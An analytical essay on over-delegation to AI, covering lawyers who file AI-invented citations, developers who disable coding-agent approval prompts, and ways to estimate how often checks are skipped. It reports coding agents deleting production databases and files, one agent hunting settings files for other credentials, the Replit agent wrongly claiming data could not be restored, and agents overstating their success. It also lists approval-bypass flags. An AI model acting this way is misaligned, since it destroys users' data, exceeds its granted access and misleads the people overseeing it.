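By 2026 a lawyer could make a similar mistake with a product designed for lawyers. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerns Steven Howe, whom a court had appointed at public expense to represent a man convicted of drug trafficking. Howe had never been disciplined in a 40-year career. A member of his staff uploaded the court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw, and CoCounsel drafted the appeal. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious partly because the file they received was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

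Every authority in Howe's briefs was real, but three of the quotations appeared in none of them, and the briefs misstated what two of the cases had decided. Howe wrote that the court in one of those cases had overturned a tougher sentence, when the court had upheld it. A citation lookup would not have revealed these errors. Howe would have had to open the cases and search for the quoted words, which takes only a few minutes per quotation. Laziness doesn't explain this well, since he put six hours into the draft. He seems to have spent the time improving the text and assumed that its sources were sound.

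That assumption was unsafe. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which AI tools made for legal research hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Howe was not the last person to be caught. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI and missing legal authority, mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

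A lawyer may cite an invented case without opening an AI tool. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that Ravinder Dhillon, a senior British prosecutor, had relied on an invented case in the High Court. According to an extract quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. If so, she may have thought she was doing ordinary research. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

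### Who gets caught

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since April 2025. A case qualifies if a court or tribunal issues a decision that discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Some entries record nothing worse than a warning.

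The database held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin told Robert he did not think this was many, "all things considered". The number is a minimum because it includes only cases where a court noticed the problem and wrote about it. American cases are probably overrepresented because American court records are easier to search.

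Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed a copy downloaded on October 12, when it contained 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The few others included expert witnesses and judges.

People without a lawyer are a weaker example of over-delegation than lawyers, who have the training to check a citation and a professional duty to do so. Liu and colleagues note that many self-represented litigants do not know that AI can invent cases. They also lack access to commercial legal databases and may struggle to tell whether a real case helps them, so checking is harder for them than for a lawyer and catches fewer errors. If they can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to an AI-written brief may be a worse one that they write alone.

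In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, examined 114 American cases from Charlotin's database to see which lawyers get caught. The cases were decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone, another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Five lawyers were implicated more than once, one of them in four cases in 30 days.

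Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up much of the list even if their lawyers were no more reckless than others. To compare firms fairly, we would need to know how many AI-assisted filings small and large firms each make. Small firms may also find checking harder. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff, and Schwartz had only a limited research subscription. A large firm can have a junior lawyer check every citation before a partner signs.

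ChatGPT appeared in 18 of the 34 cases in which Pfefferkorn could identify the tool. Vaquill's larger count has a similar share, about 57 of 117, but also has 30 to 40 cases involving products sold to lawyers. Courts usually do not record which tool produced the error, so either share could be substantially wrong.

### What lawyers tell the court

Judges often order lawyers to explain nonexistent citations, and the answers are public. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected these explanations from court records in 2025. The lawyers blamed deadlines, illness, computer trouble and, most often, their assistants. Their explanations fall into three groups that show different things about willingness to delegate, though many lawyers offered more than one.

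Some lawyers file fake citations because they do not know how often AI tools invent them. A California lawyer who used four chatbots said he had not known that they frequently make up legal sources. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in early cases repeatedly said the same, or said they had thought the tool was equivalent to a legal database. These lawyers over-delegated, because over-delegation depends on the tool's real failure rate, not the rate they assumed. But they believed the tool was much more reliable than it was, so their cases are weak evidence of what people do once they understand the risk.

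Ignorance has become a less believable excuse. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) notes that lawyers could plausibly claim it when the problem was new. By February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, could list news stories, training courses, articles and judges' warnings about the problem. But a lawyer may know that ChatGPT invents cases and still assume that a Westlaw product does not. A Louisiana lawyer told a court that she had verified her citations with Westlaw Precision without realising that it used AI.

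**Some lawyers knew the risk but neglected to check.** A lawyer in Washington, DC, admitted ignoring a warning from the legal database Lexis to double-check the citations its AI tool gave. The tool had never caused a problem before. In Michigan, lawyers said they normally verified AI output strictly but had not done so when their internet connection failed shortly before a midnight deadline. Liu and colleagues cite several other lawyers who said they had no time to check.

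These are the clearest cases of willingness to delegate, because the lawyers knew the tool could fail and relied on it anyway. Time pressure is only a partial defence. An hour to check citations is harder to spare just before a deadline than a week earlier, but a lawyer who has no time to look up a case can delete it or ask for more time. Schwartz and LoDuca had already obtained an extra month before they filed.

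Some lawyers continue to neglect the risk even after an opponent points it out. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants complained in January 2026 that a brief contained fabricated quotations. The lawyer admitted revising it with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a correction the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*).

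Some lawyers file citations that do not exist because they trust another person's work without checking it. A Florida lawyer with no experience of appeals hired a freelance paralegal to draft a brief, then read and filed it without looking at the cases. A lawyer in Hawaii did much the same with a draft from another lawyer, and LoDuca also trusted a colleague. Someone else may have decided to trust an AI system, but the lawyer whose signature was supposed to guarantee the filing often didn't know that.

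Reading a colleague's draft only for style was probably less foolish before 2023. Liu and colleagues say that invented citations existed before language models but were rare, so a supervisor could reasonably assume that a case in a trusted colleague's draft existed. Once the colleague started using a chatbot, invented citations became more likely, but the supervisor checked no more than before. The AI system gained effective autonomy that the supervisor had never agreed to give it.

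All these explanations come from people who were trying to reduce their punishment, and blaming an assistant is especially convenient. In a 2023 Colorado case described by Vaquill, the lawyer found the fake citations before the hearing, did not tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. Some apparent failures of supervision were therefore probably neglect.

Where the explanation is true, a supervisor's caution about AI may make no difference. A Texas lawyer in 404 Media's collection still used a dictation phone and said he did not use AI. His law clerk used AI to draft a filing while his usual assistant was away, and the lawyer read the draft without thoroughly checking the cases. He banned his staff from using AI only after the fake citations reached the court.

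## How much freedom do developers give coding agents?

A coding agent makes changes itself, so a mistake can do damage before anyone sees it, whereas a lawyer who relies on a chatbot can still check the document before filing it. Agent makers therefore let users choose when the agent must stop and ask for permission. These settings show how much autonomy people grant more directly than anything in cars or law offices, and one maker has published figures on how people use them.

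### What an approval prompt asks

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer. When a developer types a request such as "fix the failing login test", the agent reads the relevant files, edits the code and runs the test, using any error message to try again until the test passes. It does much of this through the shell, a program that carries out typed commands. A shell command can run a test, but it can also delete a folder or send a file to a stranger's server. Unless somebody restricts it, the agent has the same access as the developer who started it.

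An approval prompt interrupts this loop by showing the user the next action and waiting for a yes or no. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. It could read and search files without asking, since that changes nothing.

The user has to judge what an action will affect, as well as whether it fits the task. In one example adapted from Anthropic's log of agent misbehaviour during use by its own staff, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to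 a colleague. At a glance, either command would have looked roughly like what the user had asked for.

Building a single new feature can trigger dozens of permission prompts, according to Docker's *YOLO Mode* (2026). Docker sells isolated environments for agents, so it profits if developers give up on prompts, but the number is plausible for an agent that asks before each edit, test and installation. The developer also has to stay at the computer to answer the prompts.

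### From single approvals to full bypass

Users who don't turn approvals off can still write allow-rules, which name kinds of command that the agent may run without asking. A narrow rule might cover only a program that tidies the layout of code. The rule `Bash(python:*)` permits nearly everything, though it looks almost as narrow. It covers only commands in Bash, a common shell, that start the programming language Python, but the agent can write the Python program itself, and that program can delete files or contact a server.

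Users can also click "don't ask again" when a prompt appears. They then give up future checks while mainly trying to get past the current one.

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that works like a separate computer with its own files. The agent can act freely inside it but cannot reach the developer's other projects or passwords unless somebody has put them there. If the agent breaks the sandbox, the developer can delete it and make another. This limits the damage the agent can do rather than how often it must ask permission. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because the user must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

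Turning approvals off removes the prompts altogether. Docker lists the switches in the main tools:

| Tool | How to turn approvals off |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | `--full-auto`, or `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` to drop the sandbox too |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | `--yolo`, or Ctrl+Y during a session |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | `--allow-all` or `--yolo` |
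| Cursor | Auto-run, in the settings |

Anthropic says its switch for skipping permissions is "unsafe in most situations", and both Anthropic and OpenAI put "dangerously" in the names of their switches. Unlike Schwartz, who thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine, a developer who types `--dangerously-skip-permissions` has been warned of a risk, but not told how large it is.

### How many developers loosen the settings

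In August 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people use these settings in Claude Code. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals off. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point turned approvals off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

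Most of those rules appear to be very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules like the Python one, which it considers "essentially equivalent in practice". If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote rules has one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about a quarter of all users have such a rule.

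The figures show that the default prompts do not restrict developers for long. They are less informative about how much freedom agents have in a typical session. The 62% includes both people who clicked "don't ask again" once and people who never see a prompt. The 25% counts sessions rather than people, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it. It also leaves out sessions that start with prompts on but have a rule like `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent do almost as much without asking. The share of sessions in which the agent can do most things without asking is therefore probably above a quarter.

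Anthropic published these numbers to support its upcoming switch to auto mode as the default for most subscribers. In auto mode, a second AI model screens the agent's actions. The switch looks safer if users have already abandoned the old approval prompts. This motive doesn't make the numbers wrong, and only Anthropic could have counted them. But it chose which ones to release, and it didn't say how many of the sessions with approvals off ran in a sandbox.

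That missing figure matters because a sandbox can make turning approvals off the right decision. Suppose a developer whose time is worth $90 an hour takes ten seconds to read a command, which costs 25 cents, and catches 80% of dangerous commands by reading properly. On a laptop with access to customer data, a dangerous command might do $20,000 of damage on average, so reading is worthwhile if more than one command in 64,000 is dangerous. In a sandbox that holds only a copy of the code, the same command might waste $50 of work, so reading is worthwhile only if more than one in 160 is dangerous. If one in 5,000 of an agent's commands is dangerous, it makes sense to keep approvals on for the laptop and turn them off in the sandbox.

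One developer wants as few interruptions as possible, ideally none, in order to run several agents at once and leave the computer, and concludes that this requires a disposable virtual machine (*agentic coding setup*, domenic.me). Others seem to have turned approvals off out of irritation. Anthropic says that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

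We can't tell whether most sessions with approvals off ran in well-isolated sandboxes or on ordinary work laptops. If most ran in sandboxes, the 25% would mainly show developers replacing a poor check with a better one. If most ran on work laptops, it would be among the strongest evidence of over-delegation, because these users are technically skilled and have seen the word "dangerously" in the option's name.

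### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which customers depended on. The next day its founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, in which he blames both Cursor, the coding tool, and Railway, the company that hosted the data.

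The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit in which Railway stores data. This required an API token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and says he didn't know it could do anything else. The token could also delete production data, which the agent did with a single request, and the whole episode took nine seconds.

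Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so they seemed to have been deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

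Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, that the company recovered all the data. Railway also keeps backups at another site in case of disasters, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than the widely shared post implied, although the deletion did cause disruption.

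Crane does not say whether approvals were off. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that he was watching from his computer when it happened, but found out something was wrong when people began texting him that systems were going down. Either Cursor sent the request without asking him, or he approved it without realizing what it would do. Either way, the agent had enough effective autonomy to delete the company's data while its founder watched.

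He relied on written safety rules in the project's settings, one of several precautions that he believed the vendors recommended. A model can fail to follow such rules. With an approval prompt, separate software holds the command back until the user answers. The agent later listed the rules it had broken, in what Crane calls a confession. Its statement is good evidence that it had been given the rules but poor evidence of why it broke them, since a model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour without a reliable record of what caused it.

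The case is an imperfect example of over-delegation, because Crane never meant to give an agent access to live data. He thought the agent was working on a test copy, where a mistake would do little harm. He underestimated the possible loss, and better information would probably have changed his behaviour, since he writes that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do.

Crane did not control some of the missing checks. Customers who deleted something on Railway's website could undo it for 48 hours, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to those deletions. Crane also says that Railway had no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but accepts that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Each has a reason to blame the other,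 since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had customers to reassure.

An agent in Anthropic's log also went looking for credentials, as the one at PocketOS had. After hitting a login error partway through a task, it began searching settings files for other tokens instead of asking the user. When agents can read files freely, approval prompts may do little to stop such a search, and can at best stop the agent from using what it finds. A developer who keeps an unrestricted token on the same machine has therefore given the agent more autonomy than the approval settings show.

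### Other deleted data

In the best-known earlier case, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with the agent of Replit, an online coding platform. Lemkin reported on X that the agent had deleted his production database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. He had given that instruction only in the chat. The agent already had access to the live data and could run commands without approval. It then told him that he could not restore the database, but Replit's rollback feature worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically.

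In a case from July 2026, a developer granted access more deliberately. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) recounts a Reddit post by the developer, who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let the model run commands and fix problems by itself. Antipov faults the setup for lacking isolation, restricted access and manual confirmation of dangerous commands. This is the only one of the recent cases in which the published account indicates that approvals were off.

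The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma needs a "shadow" database for this, a scratch copy that it empties first. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from an outdated plan that left out two of them. This erased the users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The agent then stopped and reported what it had done.

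The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site. Antipov notes that it was not a critical service. This setup was the most permissive of the group but may also have been the least unreasonable, because losing data from a hobby site with backups does little harm. An approval prompt would have helped only a knowledgeable reader, because the command's name, `prisma migrate diff`, suggests that it only compares things.

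In September 2026 another developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer has since deleted the post, and nobody else appears to have confirmed the story. According to the retelling in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analyses old stock-options data and had completed most of its tasks when it had to rebuild a test environment. The environment contained junctions, Windows shortcuts that make a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found.

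It did this with a clean-up script it had written, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a report on the French site Developpez.com. None of these accounts gives the approval setting. If Claude Code asked for approval, the developer could have seen a request to run a script that cleared out a test folder, which was part of the job. To see the danger, they would have had to read the script and remember that the folder contained junctions. Once the script started, it deleted about 470 files a second, too fast for anyone to step in.

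Missing backups made the loss much worse, though no stray credential was involved. The agent also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the files, and the developer could not recover the history. Other Reddit users criticised the lack of a copy on another machine. Many developers rely on Git because it protects against most bad edits, but a repository on the same disk does not help if the agent destroys it too. Copying the project to an online service would have taken minutes and, unlike an approval prompt, would have worked even if nobody understood the script.

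### A deletion that AI apparently did not cause

*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) describes another possible case, from October 2026. It relays a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose unnamed sources said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish television series. The season was weeks from its November 22 premiere, and the broadcaster, TV4, postponed it to 2027.

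Days later TV4 denied that AI was involved. Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the channel's investigation found a person had deleted the show by mistake. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, though they would lose several months.

TV4 might prefer to blame a clumsy employee rather than a reckless experiment, but a named executive gave its account, while the sources for the AI version stayed anonymous. People have always deleted important files by accident, and when the backup fails, the loss is just as serious whether a person or an AI deleted them. Unless new information comes out, the incident should not count as evidence of over-delegation.

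## How common is over-delegation?

Court records and news reports contain hundreds of examples of people trusting an AI system too far. We can't tell from them whether this happens in one use out of ten or one out of a million, because hardly anyone records the uses that went well.

### What a list of incidents leaves out

The security company Cyera compiled one of the longer lists of AI agent incidents, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). Halamish and Tokarev used a language model to sort 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, then reviewed the results by hand. They found 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker. How rare this makes such cases depends on how many times agents ran in that period. The rate would be about one in 53,000 runs if they ran 10 million times, or one in 53 million if they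 ran 10 billion times.

The number of failures is uncertain too. Halamish and Tokarev think they found only a fraction of them, since a company that quickly contains a leak has little reason to announce it. Dramatic failures, such as the PocketOS deletion on their list, are easier to find. Other failures come to light because somebody was already looking. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes how the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell learned from its opponents that an emergency motion contained false citations, then reviewed its work and found errors in earlier submissions. After a filing by the district attorney's office in Nevada County, California, cited nonexistent cases, an investigation found serious citation errors in three more of the office's cases, according to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*.

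Incident counts also rise when more people use the technology. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a steep increase that they link to the spread of coding agents. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) reported a sevenfold rise in 2025 in the number of litigants caught misusing AI. Neither increase shows that people became more careless. If use grows tenfold while incidents grow sevenfold, the rate per use falls by 30%.

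### Users, uses and harm

"How common is over-delegation?" can mean at least three things: the share of users who ever over-delegate, the share of uses in which someone skips a check worth making (the skip rate), or the share of uses that end in harm (the harm rate).

Suppose 100 developers each run 500 agent sessions in a year, or 50,000 in total. Sixty of the developers skip a worthwhile check at least once. They do so in 2,000 sessions altogether, and ten of those sessions end in damage. In this example, 60% of developers over-delegated at least once, 4% of sessions involved a skipped check, and 0.02% of sessions involved a skipped check that ended in damage. A journalist could truthfully report any of these figures, and each would give readers a very different impression.

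Figures for whether something has ever happened are easy to misread, because they can be high even when the behaviour is rare. *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from the company Pluto Security on organisations that run at least 1,000 agent sessions a month. In 94% of them, at least one session ran with permission prompts off. If each organisation ran exactly 1,000 sessions, and one session in 350 had prompts off at random, about 94% of the organisations would have at least one such session. Pluto's research director, Yotam Perkal, warned that the figure "isn't a share of users". The survey in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) needs the same caution, because a company with thousands of sessions is counted in the 65% even if only one agent acted out of scope.

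The skip rate matters most for the argument about human caution because it measures what people do, while the harm rate also depends on the machine. If a carmaker halves its system's failure rate, crashes will fall even if drivers watch the road as little as before.

### Cars: many distractions, few crashes

The 211 frontal collisions in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation amount to about one for every 9,500 of the two million cars with the system. This harm rate is crude and probably too low for regular users, because some owners rarely used Autopilot and NHTSA set aside other crashes for lack of data. The true rate is still tiny compared with the share of time that volunteers in the IIHS field studies spent on things other than driving, which was over 30% in the most distracted group.

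That share is not a skip rate either, since a driver can eat a sandwich while watching the road. We also need to know how many crashes watching prevents. Suppose a driver would get $6 an hour of entertainment from looking at a phone instead of the road. At 60 mph, that is 10 cents a mile. If we count a fatal crash as a $10 million loss, watching is worthwhile if it prevents more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and the threshold is lower if we also count injuries and damaged cars. Finding out whether watching prevents that many would require comparing crashes per mile when drivers watched and when they didn't.

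NHTSA cannot make that comparison. In a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out that carmakers do not have to tell the agency how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA says it has not adjusted its crash reports for miles driven.

Tesla has published its own comparisons, and its executives have claimed that FSD is ten times safer than a human driver. The senators, drawing on a Reuters investigation, give reasons to doubt this. Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag went off, but compared them with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which were milder. It also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features. Tesla can also lose the data from a severe crash that destroys the car's transmitter.

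Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver sees the car heading for a barrier, takes over and crashes eight seconds later, the crash would appear in NHTSA's reports but not in Tesla's count. All these choices make FSD look safer, though the letter doesn't show by how much.

Even a fair crash rate would measure the car and its driver together, averaging owners who watch constantly with owners who sleep. On the best reading of the evidence, regular users often look away when they should be watching, and very few of these lapses end in a crash. The estimate of how often they look away is based on a few dozen volunteers who knew they were on camera.

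### Courts: one count, very different rates

In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, the legal software company Clio calls hallucinated citations "extraordinarily rare". It compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 40,000. Those 40 million cases contain some 200 million filings, so the rate per filing is lower still. Clio sells AI tools to lawyers, but it acknowledges the two main weaknesses of its calculation, which are that many fake citations go undetected and that most filings did not involve AI.

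Most filings also contain no legal argument, such as a notice that a lawyer has moved office, so they have no citations for an AI to invent. The relevant denominator is the number of briefs written with AI that cite cases, which nobody has counted. Hicks cites a 2026 industry survey in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI at work, and another in which 96% of summer trainees at law firms said they did, up from 80% a year earlier. But some of these people may use AI only for tasks like email, and not to write briefs.

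Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, in Santa Clara County, California. It found them in almost none of the complaints examined from 2022 and in more than a third of those from 2026. One commercial detector labelled anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on filings from before ChatGPT and on filings from Charlotin's database, which AI had almost certainly helped to write. This makes the estimate more trustworthy, but it still covers all AI use, including by people who checked each line.

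The number of undetected fakes is a bigger unknown. Suppose that one filing in 20 is a brief that cites cases, and that people wrote a fifth of those briefs with AI. That makes 2 million AI-assisted briefs. Suppose also that each documented case involves one bad brief, and that an unchecked brief has a 22% chance of containing a fake, as it would with 20 citations and the lowest error rate that Liu and colleagues measured. The same 955 cases then fit all of the following:

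| Share of bad briefs that end up documented | Bad briefs in total | AI-assisted briefs with a fake | AI-assisted briefs nobody checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,910 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 9,550 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 95,500 | 4.8% | 22% |

The table ranges from very few lawyers filing AI-assisted briefs without checking them, at the top, to more than one in five such briefs going to court unchecked, at the bottom.

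The top row is hard to believe. A bad brief enters the database only if an opponent or judge looks up the citation, somebody raises the matter with the court, the court writes about it, and Charlotin hears of the decision. If each of these four steps happens half the time, about 6% of bad briefs would be documented, and roughly one in 29 AI-assisted briefs would have gone out unchecked.

Opposing lawyers miss some fake citations, and others are corrected without appearing in a court decision. In the California case *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the court refused to award the opposing party its legal fees because that party's lawyers should have caught the fake citations. Clio describes a lawyer who found hallucinated citations in an opponent's brief and warned him privately. He threatened her with sanctions, then filed a corrected version about a week later without admitting anything, so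 no judge had to write about it.

Detection also seems to vary by court, since many state decisions are harder to find. UNC Law Library counted about 720 federal cases in Charlotin's data and 340 from state courts, although state trial courts handle nearly all American cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Federal briefs may cite more cases on average, but that is unlikely to explain why the far busier state courts account for less than a third of the total.

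The best guess for the skip rate in AI-assisted briefs therefore seems to be a few percent, but it could easily be off by a factor of five. Two of the inputs, the share of filings that are briefs and the share of briefs written with AI, are little more than placeholders. If half as many briefs were written with AI, every percentage in the table would double.

### Coding agents: better data, same gap

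Coding should be the easiest domain to measure because agent makers can count sessions, but the published figures don't show how often users skip review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approvals off, but an unknown share of these run in a sandbox. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but careful users would also approve most prompts because nearly all commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who rejected only dangerous commands would approve 99.9%.

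Anthropic has also compared harm under different settings. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026 and whose users had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file counted as 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database as 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company as 10. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer.

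The 6.3% is the share of flagged, manually approved sessions that contained serious harm, so it cannot be converted into a rate for all manually approved sessions without the share that was flagged. If the safety systems flag one session in 1,000, a million sessions produce 1,000 flagged ones, of which 63 contain serious harm, or about one session in 16,000. If the systems flag one in ten, 6,300 sessions contain serious harm, or about one in 160. Any harm the systems failed to flag would add to these figures.

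The comparison between the two settings has a related weakness. Auto mode sessions run longer without interruption, so the systems might flag more of them. If they flagged 100 out of 100,000 manual sessions and 500 out of 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about 6 manual sessions and 12 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then be worse overall, despite its lower rate of serious harm among flagged sessions. Users also choose their settings. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and people who follow this advice do their most dangerous work with manual approval on, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

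The flagged sessions show that serious, unrequested harm gets past the approval prompts. Either users approved the harmful action or one of their own allow-rules let it through. Counting only sessions with approvals off would miss this kind of over-delegation.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) avoids the flagging problem by collecting entire sessions, whether or not anything went wrong. The data come from developers who install a tool that records their work with coding agents and publishes it alongside their code. By September 2026 the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. In 41.1% of sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. That share rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in the most recent months.

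Letting an agent write all the code is not over-delegation if the developer checks the result. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, and did so about as often when it wrote all the code. They were clearly paying some attention, but a developer can complain that a button doesn't work without having read any code. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines when vibe coding, compared with 56% in sessions where they also wrote code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share could reflect better code or less scrutiny.

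Security provides a more direct test. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated scanner on the code before and after each change. Vibe coding introduced 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for code that humans and agents wrote together and 0.12 for code that humans wrote alone. Suppose that spending two hours reading each 1,000 lines, at a cost of $180, would lower the rate from 0.47 to 0.15. The reading would be worthwhile if the average vulnerability did more than about $560 of damage. That much damage is plausible for a shop's payment page but not for a weekend game. The calculation also assumes that the extra vulnerabilities come from a lack of human involvement, but vibe coders may build different things.

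Trusting the agent's own account is a less risky way to skip a check. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A developer who always took the agent's word would be misled in about one of every 55 sessions.

SWE-chat covers people who chose to publish their sessions. They may be unusually keen on agents, or unusually careful because others can read what they did, and open-source projects may have less to lose than a bank. Even so, the evidence on coding is hard to reconcile with a skip rate as low as the few percent that seems likely for legal briefs. If only half of the sessions with approvals off took place on machines with something worth protecting, those would still be one in eight of all sessions, not counting sessions where people approved prompts without reading them.

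### How to measure it properly

Auditing a random sample would do most to settle the question for courts. Ash (2026), in *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, asks what a careful audit of a thousand recent court documents would find. A sample that size is enough to distinguish the extremes in the table above, provided that the auditor picks briefs at random and includes those written without AI. The auditor therefore wouldn't need to know who used AI. The sample should contain about ten briefs with invented citations if only 1% of such briefs end up documented, but most likely none if half do.

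Some citation errors have nothing to do with AI, so the auditor should also check older briefs. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses this method on scientific papers. It measures how often citations match no known publication, treats the rate before language models as the normal level of typing and matching errors, and attributes the excess to AI.

Software can now do much of the checking. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested an AI agent on excerpts from briefs in which they had planted errors. It caught every nonexistent case and 84% of the misrepresented cases. It also found more than ten genuine typos that lawyers had made before language models were common. But it caught only 18% of wrong page numbers, mainly because free databases often lack official page numbers. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports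 that a newer model still missed 40% of planted errors in which only the page number was changed. An automated audit would therefore count invented cases well but undercount subtler mistakes.

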